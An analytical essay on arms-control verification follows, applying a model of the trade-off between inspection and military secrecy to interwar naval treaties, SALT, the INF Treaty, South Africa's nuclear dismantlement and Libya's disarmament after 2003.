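W is the monitor's payoff from fighting an open host. N is the host's payoff once it is newly armed, and C is its payoff if it closes itself and then fails to arm. The right side is the total to be shared, which is 100 in the example. With the same numbers as before, W can rise from 55 to at most 63.6.

Suppose satellites and spies alone have a 5% chance of detecting arming. Inspectors can raise that chance, but each percentage point they add also shifts some of the value of a war from the host to the monitor. The table shows the bounds for three sizes of that shift.

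| War value shifted per added percentage point | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe for the host | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | no limit | yes |
| 0.5 | 11% | 22% | yes |
| 1 | 14.4% | 13.6% | no |

The lower bound rises from row to row because a host that has exposed its weaknesses has more to gain from arming. In the last row, no level of openness works, because inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would tempt the monitor to attack, even though a deal would save the two states 10 between them.

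According to Coe and Vaynman, a deal is always possible in the first row, where inspectors learn nothing militarily useful, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slowly the monitor would respond. With perfect monitoring, a monitor whose partner cheats is no worse off than without a deal, so it loses nothing by trying one. They therefore attribute failed arms control to the monitor's inability to promise that it won't exploit what it sees.

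### What else is at the site

How fast the war value shifts depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on making it into weapons. Production requires large plants, which are few and hard to disguise. Weapons work is small and quick, can pass for testing ordinary explosives, and could take place at any of a country's military bases. Inspectors would have to visit many more places to have the same chance of catching it, and nearly all of them hold other secrets.

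How much an inspection reveals also depends on the host. If civilian firms own the plants and a free press covers the armed forces, inspectors will learn little that foreigners don't already know. If the army owns the plants and also keeps the government in power, the same visit may reveal how many tanks actually run, or which officers are disloyal. Such a host has more reason to refuse, whether or not it is cheating. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Access to the bases would have reassured the United States but also given it military targets.

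### Battleships and bare cupboards

Between the world wars, the great powers signed treaties at Washington and London to limit their large warships, but they did not limit their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this difference to how easily large warships could be monitored. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one from some source. The treaties included no inspections because they didn't need them, and they held back the building of large warships until the mid-1930s.

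A government may refuse inspections because it has fewer weapons than others think. Aircraft and armies were hard to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it had worked. But Britain would not accept inspections of its own forces. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack in 1925, and inspectors would have shown the French what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

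### Freeze, SALT and the INF Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences on both sides, with inspections to verify compliance. The Soviet Union refused. American officials had privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants either. By 1972 both sides had spy satellites, and they signed SALT I without inspections. It limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles themselves, because the satellites could count silos and submarines.

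Satellites may be only part of the explanation. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the Soviet Union also objected to a freeze in 1964 because it would have left the country behind in numbers. A state with fewer missiles has grounds to reject a freeze even if monitoring is perfect.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is better evidence because it did require inspections. The missiles it banned were carried on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". They later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspectors. The CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether.

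The second round produced a narrower scheme, with permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile plant on each side. The Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages, so American engineers devised an X-ray sensor that checked the dimensions of the second stage through the closed canister. Both governments knew that some violations might escape detection, but they considered the risk acceptable, and the missiles they were keeping stayed secret. In the model's terms, the new procedure reduced how much war value the states gave up for each percentage point of detection.

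Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to lose from inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were, "all that shame". The civilians outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals more than they would weaken the country. Officials who advise a government to refuse inspectors may be protecting themselves. Egel and Vaynman (2021) observe in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the trade-off depends on each side's view of what it needs to keep secret, and that this view can change.

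Sometimes the state asking for access doesn't want it. The United States occasionally proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own soil, expecting that the Soviet Union would refuse and the United States would gain the "moral high ground". Refusing such an offer is very weak evidence about whether a state is complying. In the 1990s the United States itself turned down routine inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, it did so mainly to protect its biodefence programme.

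These cases show that officials worried about the trade-off and sometimes acted on it, but they are weaker evidence that it explains most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study, which also include Iraq's, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that today's great powers stop before inspection becomes the obstacle. Their leaders don't feel the danger of going without an agreement the way their predecessors did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and each power fears that looking eager will force it to make concessions elsewhere. If so, better inspection methods would not be enough to produce a deal.

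### False alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an honest host. They say in a footnote that a modest rate of false alarms would not qualitatively change their results, though a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain.

In the numerical example, the chance of a false alarm has to be very low for inspections to deter cheating. Suppose inspections reveal nothing of military use, and any alarm, true or false, ends the deal for good. A 1% chance of a false alarm per period then halves what the deal saves, from 10 to about 5, because a false alarm will probably lead to the conflict eventually anyway. The host then has less to lose by cheating, so the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 9.5% to 25%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, it rises to 88%, and above about 6%, even certain detection would not deter the host.

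More openness may also produce more false alarms. Inspectors who take samples in more places find more things that need explaining, like the stray uranium at the South African explosives site. A compliant state may therefore reasonably want to limit access even if it has no secrets worth protecting.

In practice, agreements seldom end at the first sign of cheating. Since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, American and Soviet (later Russian) agreements have included joint commissions to resolve irregularities, and Egel and Vaynman point out that several treaties survived actual Soviet violations. Openness is safer for an honest host when it has a chance to explain itself, although the same process gives a cheating host time to invent an explanation.

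## What did South Africa open to inspectors, and what did that establish?

South Africa is the only country known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. It later let inspectors into the facilities where it had built them, although no agreement required this and no weapons were left to find. If openness can ever show that a state is compliant, it should have done so here, and it largely did. But the government had first spent almost two years as a member of the NPT without mentioning the bombs.

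### Disarmament in secret

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked officials how South Africa could dismantle its bombs and join the treaty. Armscor, the state arms company, had six complete devices and the uranium core of a seventh. Each device worked by firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. This design wastes uranium, but it is simple enough for engineers to trust without a nuclear test.

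The dates come from Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee in charge of the dismantling. South Africa closed the plant that enriched the bomb uranium on 1 February 1990 and began dismantling the first bomb that July. The dismantling was "essentially complete" by the end of June 1991. A retired academic audited it, also in secret. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Armscor returned the last of the bomb uranium to the AEC on the night of 5 September, and the safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September.

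On 30 October South Africa sent the IAEA its initial report, a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, with no explanation of what it had been for. The report was still legally complete, because it had to cover what existed in 1991, and the treaty doesn't oblige a new member to explain its past.

According to Stumpf, the government considered announcing the old programme when it joined, but decided against it. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of the country's nuclear decisions, describes South Africa at this point as afraid to admit its guilt.

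The same study argues that South African leaders resisted foreign pressure in 1977 and again in the 1980s because they didn't believe that signing the NPT would spare them punishment. This is an assurance dilemma, in which a state under pressure won't concede because it expects punishment whether or not it complies. The argument is consistent with Stumpf's account that the government thought the sanctions were really about apartheid, so joining the treaty without political reform would have been worthless.

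### Sixteen months of partial openness

In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors arrived in November, and the AEC showed them every place they asked to see but did not always tell them what it had been used for.

One of these places was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert that the IAEA itself had chosen. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors saw a corrugated metal building there, about twenty metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts said the air force used it as a store and workshop. Stumpf later revealed that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated-iron shed at the site, over one of two shafts it had dug for a nuclear test. This shed was probably the building the inspectors had visited.

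The AEC also showed them Building 5000, on its main site at Pelindaba near Pretoria, and described it as an abandoned general-purpose facility for reactor experiments. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) lists it among the programme's sites. The inspectors reported no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap and none that the declaration was incomplete. Both findings were accurate, since nobody had set off a bomb at Vastrap and the bombs no longer existed.

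The uranium was harder to explain away. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspection team, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, that there was far too much of it to be fuel for the country's research reactor. He was relieved when de Klerk disclosed the programme, "because otherwise we would have to say it". Most analysts had assumed since the 1980s that the programme existed, writes Dan Smith, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in the preface to Kelley's study.

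During those sixteen months South Africa was complying with the NPT, but it admitted inspectors and gave them narrow answers, much as a violator would have. An outsider who had found out about the shaft under the shed might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that South Africa still had bombs. Misleading answers are evidence that a state is hiding something, but it may be hiding past activity that was legal and embarrassing.

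### The invitation of March 1993

On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March. The next day he told parliament about the bombs and invited the IAEA to examine what was left, according to the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

South Africa had a good reason to destroy the documents, since bomb designs are dangerous in anyone's hands. But a government that had kept a bomb would have wanted to destroy them too, so destroying them did little to show whether South Africa had kept one. It also made the inspectors' work harder. Kelley's first lesson from his career is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly.

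Teams of about a dozen people made three visits between April and August. They saw Armscor's bomb factory, called the Circle, and the newly built laboratories nearby where engineers had meant to develop more advanced weapons. They also saw a high-security vault at an ammunition depot and a disused coal mine where Armscor had once kept the first device. They could interview staff and read most of the surviving records. South Africa also gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", as Stumpf put it, and according to Kelley it granted every request.

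The first meetings were tense. Most of the inspectors had spent nearly two years in Iraq and were used to being lied to. The South Africans had watched them destroy buildings and equipment there and didn't want the same treatment. Kelley says the two sides were cooperating within a day or two.

Two subjects stayed closed by agreement. The inspectors could not investigate which foreigners had supplied the programme, because South Africa had been under sanctions and the answers could have led to prosecutions. Nor could they ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs, since this might have revealed the country's conventional strength soon after a costly war in Angola. (South Africa did open its missile programme separately to the United States, whose personnel destroyed much of it.)

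Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and says they didn't prevent the team from reaching an answer. This is convincing for the restriction on delivery systems, but less so for the one on suppliers. To estimate how much enriched uranium a plant could have produced, inspectors need to know how much uranium went in. Some of the uranium that went into the enrichment plant before 1980 came from abroad, and the AEC had already withheld the shipping documents in 1992.

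### Checking the uranium

A hidden bomb needs hidden uranium, so the most important question was whether South Africa had made more than it declared. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a small stream rich in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a large stream of depleted uranium that contains little of it. Whatever goes in has to come out somewhere:

U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

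Inspectors could therefore try to measure everything else and calculate the amount of product. But the plant's 270-odd cylinders of depleted uranium held more uranium-235 than all the highly enriched uranium did. The depleted uranium was worth almost nothing, so nobody had measured it carefully. If the cylinders held 1,500 kilograms of uranium-235, for example, and the measurements were accurate to within 4%, the calculated amount of product could be off by 60 kilograms.

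Cirincione (2004), in *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade*, put South Africa's stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and another 55 kilograms enriched to 80%. Stumpf says that the first device contained uranium enriched to about 80%, so the 55 kilograms may well be its core. The remaining 330 kilograms would make six more cores of the same size. When the inspectors calculated the balance in 1992, they found an "apparent discrepancy" and could not tell at first whether it came from poor measurements or missing material.

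The inspectors also asked how much the plant could have produced. The rules required the AEC to keep records for only five years, but it had kept them for about fifteen. The records showed which parts of the plant had been running, how much uranium had gone in and, from 1980, how much electricity the plant had used. An enrichment specialist on the team used them to reconstruct the plant's history with a hand calculator. He had to allow for a reaction in August 1979 between the uranium gas and the hydrogen that carried it, which stopped production of highly enriched uranium for almost two years.

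He told PNNL that he did not know the declared amount until he had given his own estimate. An inspector who knows that amount beforehand can find reasons to adjust the losses until the total matches it. He also said that the work would have been hopeless without help from the people who had run the plant and the scientists who had studied its chemistry.

The records could have been forged, so the team took samples to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink independently and got the same results. The specialist had never doubted the records. After reading them for a while, he could recognise the habits of individual operators, which he thought nobody could fake.

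By September 1993 the IAEA had concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared stock and that the discrepancy had shrunk enough for ordinary uncertainty to explain it. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, gives some of the credit to de Klerk's disclosure, which let inspectors account for the time the uranium had spent in the weapons. In its own report, the IAEA credits talks with AEC officials and a closer reading of the records.

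The report doesn't give the size of the remaining discrepancy. By Cirincione's figures, one extra core would have required producing about 14% more than the declared stock. An estimate accurate to within 5% would have exposed that, but one accurate to within 20% might not have. Outsiders have to trust that the inspectors' margin of error was closer to 5%.

### Matching parts to paperwork

The inspectors then had to confirm the destruction of bombs they had never seen. They had some surviving log books that recorded which components had gone into each device, brief handwritten lists from the dismantling, and a number of damaged parts. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague, who could follow the Afrikaans, spent about four days in a vault comparing identification numbers on the parts with those in the books, and found that they matched. An audit of transfers between Armscor and the AEC showed that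 all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back.

South Africa had no records of dismantling the experimental models or the first device, which Armscor had kept for a possible demonstration. There were also no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the experiments, because the engineers had thought of it as ordinary metal. But the records of highly enriched uranium were good, and these matter more because a bomb of this kind cannot work without that material.

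The team also witnessed the test shafts at Vastrap being filled with sand and concrete. It applied the sensible standard that reopening the shafts should be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

Kelley estimates that the weapons work took about 30 person-days in the field. He did most of it himself, because he was the only IAEA employee with clearance to see bomb designs, and the agency couldn't let inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons learn how to make them. Accounting for the uranium took hundreds of person-days. Between November 1991 and September 1993, the agency sent 22 missions to South Africa and inspected individual sites more than 150 times.

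The formal end came only in 2010, when the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that it could account for all the country's nuclear material. The delay makes the doubt look more serious than it was, because the agency draws that conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol, which South Africa did not sign until 2002. Much of the remaining work was measuring uranium in waste, including thousands of drums on a cobra-infested hill. This work continued until 2012, and Kelley describes it as an accounting problem that raised no fear of a revived weapons programme.

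Nobody could repeat the weapons check now. The team advised South Africa to keep the remaining records for three months and then destroy them, and Perricos remembers trucks taking them into the desert to be burned. The IAEA, which had refused to share its detailed findings with member states, then lost its own files. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the following year. Historians have therefore had to rely largely on summaries and memories.

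### What openness cost, and what South Africa kept

The secrets South Africa gave up were mostly out of date. It showed its bomb designs to very few people, after it had destroyed the bombs, and kept its suppliers and delivery systems secret. Disclosure did more harm to the government's reputation, because it had to admit to a programme it had hidden for two decades. The African National Congress (ANC), which was about to win the first democratic election, welcomed the announcement but was suspicious of it. The ANC was still asking questions in 1994, according to David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security.

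Inspections also took time and paperwork. Stumpf complained that unnecessary foreign pressure during the IAEA's investigation could, in other circumstances, have derailed the whole process. South Africa later took on more reporting by signing the Additional Protocol. In *Statement by A S. Minty, Governor for South Africa*, Minty told the IAEA's board that the protocol was worth the extra work. In return for its openness, the country gained standing. In 1995 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports. It also played a leading part in the treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

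South Africa also kept the uranium. BusinessTech reported in 2015 that the country had enough for half a dozen bombs, locked in a former silver vault at Pelindaba, and had refused repeated American requests to give it up. The government still had a stockpile in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). It has declared the material to the IAEA, but the enrichment level is classified.

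Much of the expertise also remained. Kelley thinks that Somchem, an ammunition plant where the programme began, still had the equipment, computer codes and experienced people to start another programme quickly. He also reports that in 1993 the Circle was making magnets suitable for uranium centrifuges, and that this work may have helped the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to other countries. South Africa had shown that it no longer had a bomb, but not that it was unable to build one or help someone else do so.

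### Would a state with a hidden bomb have dared?

South Africa's confession is weaker evidence of full disarmament than it seems. A government that had kept one bomb would also have needed to explain its uranium, and admitting to six dismantled devices would have been a plausible way to do so. The risk of exposure once inspectors arrived could distinguish that government from one that had kept none.

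That risk would have been considerable for a government with a hidden bomb. It would have had to falsify fifteen years of operating records or trust that its extra uranium would fall within the margin of error. Its engineers would have had to tell the same false story in separate interviews. It could not have prepared every site in advance, because the inspectors could ask to visit any of them. The uranium records were stronger evidence than the site visits. Inspectors with similar access had visited Vastrap in 1992 and accepted the story about the workshop, so visits would probably not have been enough to deter such a government.

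The coming election made hiding a bomb riskier than inspections alone did, because a new government would soon inherit the bomb, have access to the archives, and have no reason to protect its predecessors. Albright had been an unofficial adviser to the ANC's nuclear policy team and was able to visit the former production sites and meet their staff in 1994, according to HRNK, a human-rights group that later hosted a talk by him. No hidden weapon has been found in the decades since.

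### How much of the trust came from politics?

Political change was probably the main reason South Africa disarmed. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* accepts the usual view that the end of apartheid was the immediate cause. Stumpf puts more weight on the end of the war in Angola, which left the bombs without a purpose. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, also considers rivalries within the government and international pressure. These explanations are compatible, and any of them would have made it easier to believe in 1993 that South Africa had no further use for a bomb.

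Suppose an outsider would have put the chance of a hidden weapon at 30% without the political changes and at 10% with them. If inspectors who had an 80% chance of finding any such weapon found nothing, the 30% estimate would fall to about 8%, as in the earlier example of a forbidden plant, and the 10% estimate would fall to about 2%.

Although apartheid was already ending in 1991, the IAEA's members still demanded proof that South Africa's declaration was complete. Political reform could explain why the country might want to disarm, but it did not show that South Africa had accounted for several hundred kilograms of uranium.

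### What nobody checked

South Africa's disclosures in 1993 made parts of its nuclear weapons programme look better than they were. The IAEA's report attributes the delay in producing usable bombs between 1982 and 1987 largely to rigorous safety testing. Kelley says that a military exercise with a dummy bomb had revealed a serious safety defect, and refers readers to a later history by Albright for the details. Albright had written in 1994 that much about the programme was now public but that doubts lingered. Ten years later, Cirincione was still asking for the exact size of the uranium stock. None of this suggests a hidden bomb, but it shows that a government can be candid about the main point and still omit or soften other details.

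The larger omission was South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programmes. Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, points out that no international body verified the end of either. The chemical programme ended before South Africa ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995. The biological programme never had an international inspection, although it violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which South Africa had ratified in 1975. South Africa developed biological weapons in the 1980s and is said to have used them. The nuclear programme, which it did open to inspectors, had broken no treaty.

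## What did Libya's disarmament after 2003 prove, and what did it hide?

Libya was a violator giving up its weapons programmes rather than a compliant state trying to prove its innocence. On 19 December 2003, Muammar Qaddafi's government admitted to secret work on nuclear and chemical weapons and promised to eliminate them. Eight years later, the people who had overthrown him found chemical weapons that he had never declared.

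Inspectors who found centrifuges in Libya were confirming its story, whereas in an innocent state they would have been refuting it. The doubt was whether Libya had confessed to everything. Suppose a government has decided to open up and still has to choose whether to declare one last item, which is worth v to it. In the earlier notation, declaring the item gives the government R − c. Hiding it gives R + v − c if inspectors miss it and −L − c if they find it. Hiding therefore pays if

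p < v/(v + R + L).

With R = 10 and L = 20, a government gains by hiding an item worth 15 if p, the chance that inspectors find that particular item, is below one third. For an item worth 1, p must be below about 3%. A government with several programmes faces a different p for each, so it may do best to confess to one and hide part of another.

### From secret talks to the airlift

In early March 2003, Libyan intelligence officials offered their British counterparts talks on giving up the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* (2018). The Americans joined the talks, which stayed secret and moved slowly. Libya kept buying equipment during the talks. In early October, German and Italian authorities intercepted a ship bound for Libya with thousands of parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that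 enrich uranium. American officials showed the Libyans photographs of the parts and gave them a recording of a telephone call between A. Q. Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

Less than two weeks later, American and British intelligence experts were visiting Libyan weapons sites. By then Libya's openness was weaker evidence of good faith than it would have been in March, because a government that has already been caught loses less by confessing.

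Some officials still withheld information. In October they told the visitors about 1,500 empty chemical bombs, but the eventual total was 3,563. When Donald Mahley, who managed the disarmament work in Libya for the United States, asked about the difference, they said that in October they had not yet believed Qaddafi would go through with disarmament.

In January 2004 the Americans flew out the nuclear weapon designs and about 25 tonnes of other documents and equipment. The cargo included two complete advanced centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. The American energy secretary later said this was only 5% of what the United States would eventually remove. In March, 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium went to Russia.

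These removals were useful whatever Qaddafi intended, because he could not enrich uranium without centrifuges and would have needed years to replace them. South Africa had kept its enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards. Kelley explains the difference by saying that other governments trusted South Africa but not Libya.

### Who checked the nuclear programme

American and British teams removed the equipment, and the IAEA checked Libya's account of it. Kelley was one of two IAEA inspectors who looked for weapons work. They spent about 30 person-days in the field, as he had in South Africa, and visited about twenty facilities. They had one day with the bomb drawings before the Americans and British took them away, because the IAEA had nowhere secure enough to keep them. From the drawings they worked out which machine tools and explosives Libya would have needed, and then looked for them.

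The Libyans agreed to every visit, including to missile factories. They refused to hand over government orders and financial records, which Kelley thinks they did to protect officials from proof of corruption. A larger problem was that no other government had briefed the inspectors on the Libyan programme. The inspectors chose sites together with the Libyans, and everything Libya declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli. They could check that Libya's account was correct, but hardly that it was complete.

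Khan's suppliers gave the IAEA a better way to check Libya's account. Libya had at first said that its centrifuge dealings with Khan began in 1995. After members of his network told the agency otherwise, Libya admitted that its officials had met him in 1984 and had bought centrifuge information from him around 1990. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that these omissions did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability. They do show that a cooperative government may correct its account only when somebody else contradicts it.

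The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) describes how Khan's network operated. In 1997 the network supplied Libya with 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. Libya later ordered 10,000 of an advanced type. The network subcontracted the work to manufacturers in other countries, and the IAEA lists thirteen countries from which the goods came, including Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland and South Africa. Parts for the advanced machines began arriving in large numbers in December 2002, but the rotors, the parts that spin, never came. The network also supplied the bomb designs, in late 2001 or early 2002. Much of its sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was electronic, so removing Libya's copies did not stop other copies from circulating.

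The IAEA distinguishes between statements that are "consistent" with its findings and those that are "not inconsistent" with them. It uses the weaker phrase when too little evidence survives to confirm a claim but nothing credible contradicts it. The agency judged Libya's account of the advanced centrifuges "consistent" because it could check the account against payment and shipping records, samples, equipment and interviews. It judged Libya's account of the programme as a whole "not inconsistent". Libya had worked in secret for two decades and kept few documents, and the agency could not fully reconstruct some parts of the programme's history.

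### The shells that Libya did not declare

Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Libya declared 24.7 tonnes of sulfur mustard, a liquid that blisters the skin and lungs. It also declared 1,390 tonnes of precursors (ingredients for chemical weapons), the 3,563 empty bombs and three former production plants.

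The declaration looked unusually frank. It included chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, which Libya could probably have left out without anyone proving what they were for. The mustard stock was about a quarter of what American intelligence had estimated. In September 2004 an American official told Congress that verification of Libya's disarmament was "essentially complete".

On 1 November 2011, Libya's new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed a stock of undeclared mustard agent (OPCW 2012). The Libyans also asked them to examine some munitions, mainly artillery shells, and the inspectors determined that these were chemical weapons too.

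The OPCW's later statements contradict its spokesman, who told CBS News that the shells were empty. The organisation's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) lists 1.6 tonnes of mustard loaded in projectiles, bombs and bomb cartridges among the remaining stock. The foreign minister's final count was 517 artillery projectiles, eight aerial bombs and 45 plastic tubes of mustard, according to the Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014).

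The OPCW's final totals, which Guterres (2018), in *Letter dated 1 February 2018 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, passed on to the Security Council, allow a comparison with the original declaration:

| | Declared in 2004 | Added after Qaddafi's fall | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur mustard | 24.7 tonnes | about 1.6 tonnes | 26.3 tonnes |
| Unfilled munitions and parts | 3,563 | 207 | 3,770 |

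The undeclared mustard was only 6% of the total by weight, but it mattered more than that figure suggests because it was already loaded into several hundred munitions. Libya's declared mustard was in bulk containers, and bulldozers had crushed its declared bombs in 2004, so on paper it had no means of delivering the agent. It is unclear how useful the filled munitions would have been. Neither side fired chemical weapons in the 2011 war, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Chemical Overview* suggests that the stock may not have been in usable condition.

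OPCW inspectors had worked in Libya regularly since 2004 without finding any of this. IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures* explains that their routine inspections start from a state's own declaration. Any member of the convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site, but none had done so by 2012. A government requesting one would also have needed some idea of where to look.

The shells therefore had almost no chance of being detected, so even such a minor item was worth hiding. The nuclear programme was much riskier to hide, because Western intelligence had followed its suppliers and those suppliers might talk. This fits the model well, but it doesn't prove that Qaddafi weighed the risks this way. Subordinates may have kept the shells back on their own initiative, as they had with some of the bombs in October 2003.

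A change of government exposed what the inspectors had missed. Qaddafi had ruled since 1969 and, unlike South Africa's leaders in 1993, had little reason to plan for a successor who would tell the OPCW what he had hidden.

### Candour in one field, concealment in another

Libya's willingness to hand over its bomb designs was weak evidence that it was not hiding mustard gas, though in 2004 it was natural to think otherwise. Suppose an outsider put the chance of hidden chemical weapons at 40%, and that Libya, once caught, was 95% likely to surrender its nuclear programme if it had none and 90% likely if it did. The surrender would then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 39%. Clean visits to declared chemical sites would hardly lower it further, because inspectors could not have found the hidden shells there.

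For the same reason, the discovery of the shells cast little doubt on the nuclear findings, which were based on equipment the Americans had removed and information from suppliers who had no reason to protect Libya's story. According to Kelley, the IAEA had concluded by 2018 that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material or facilities.

American officials had long held up Libya's disarmament as a model for other countries. Busch and Pilat (2013), in *Disarming Libya?*, question whether it was as successful as its admirers first said. They still see opportunities in cooperative verification, but argue that any such arrangement will meet some of the same difficulties, however favourable the circumstances. That is a fair judgement, although the nuclear disarmament was more clearly successful than the chemical. The nuclear programme was gone, but inspectors who supervised the destruction of Libya's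 declared chemical weapons programme could not tell whether Libya had declared everything. Washington announced success without knowing.

### Why did Qaddafi give in?

Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?* describes a sharp debate over how much credit force and diplomacy each deserve. Officials in the Bush administration emphasised the invasion of Iraq and the interception of the centrifuge shipment. The timing partly supports them. Qaddafi had agreed in principle to a visit by foreign experts in September 2003, but the arrangements stalled until the Americans confronted his officials with the intercepted parts.

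However, Libya had made its offer before the invasion of Iraq began. Martin Indyk, a former American diplomat, says that Libyan officials offered to give up their chemical weapons as early as May 1999, but the Americans insisted that Libya first settle with the families of the victims of the 1988 airliner bombing over Lockerbie, Scotland. Flynt Leverett, a former National Security Council official, says that in 2003 Washington promised to lift its sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled the programmes. Both accounts support the view that sanctions and diplomacy led Libya to disarm. But the CIA reported that Libya renewed its contacts with foreign suppliers of chemical weapons materials after the United Nations suspended its own sanctions in April 1999.

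Kelley emphasises that Libya gave up a failing programme. Libya had no complete set of linked centrifuges and had enriched no uranium, and the IAEA judged it unable to design or make the components of a bomb. But the programme had been failing for twenty years, and Libya had still doubled its centrifuge order from 5,000 to 10,000, so failure alone cannot explain why Libya stopped in 2003.

The explanations are compatible. Sanctions had made Libya want a deal by 1999, and the programme was so weak that Libya would lose little by giving it up. The war in Iraq and the intercepted ship probably determined when it did. If so, disarmament was poor evidence that Qaddafi's aims had changed, because he was trading machines that did not work for access to the oil market.

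### The reward, and what happened in 2011

The United States rewarded Libya in stages. It lifted its ban on travel to Libya in February 2004, allowed most trade in April and restored direct diplomatic ties in June. In September it ended most of the remaining sanctions and unfroze Libyan assets. This gave Libya a reason to keep cooperating, but only while it had more to gain. Kelley says that cooperation stopped quickly once sanctions were gone. The IAEA, however, reported in 2008 that Libya had given it prompt and unrestricted access since December 2003. Kelley may mean Libya's voluntary help with weapons questions, which the agency's regular inspectors needed less.

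Chemical disarmament slowed. In 2007 Libya withdrew from a contract with the United States for an incinerator to burn its mustard agent. One American official attributed this partly to Qaddafi's anger that North Korea had got a better deal. Libya did not begin destroying the agent until October 2010, and had destroyed little more than half of its declared stock when the plant broke down in February 2011.

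An uprising began that month. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and an American-led coalition started bombing two days later. NATO's campaign lasted seven months, and in October Libyans captured and killed Qaddafi. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO's main aim was to overthrow him. Even if that overstates the case, two of the governments that had rewarded him for disarming helped bring him down.

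This makes the reward look less secure to a government considering a similar bargain. In the earlier example, a state gains 7 by opening up. Suppose it would lose 50 if it were overthrown, and the weapons it is giving up would have prevented that. A 14% chance of being overthrown would then cancel the gain. This creates an assurance dilemma, which is sharpest for violators who are thinking of stopping, because a state without weapons has no such protection to lose unless its enemies wrongly believe it is armed.

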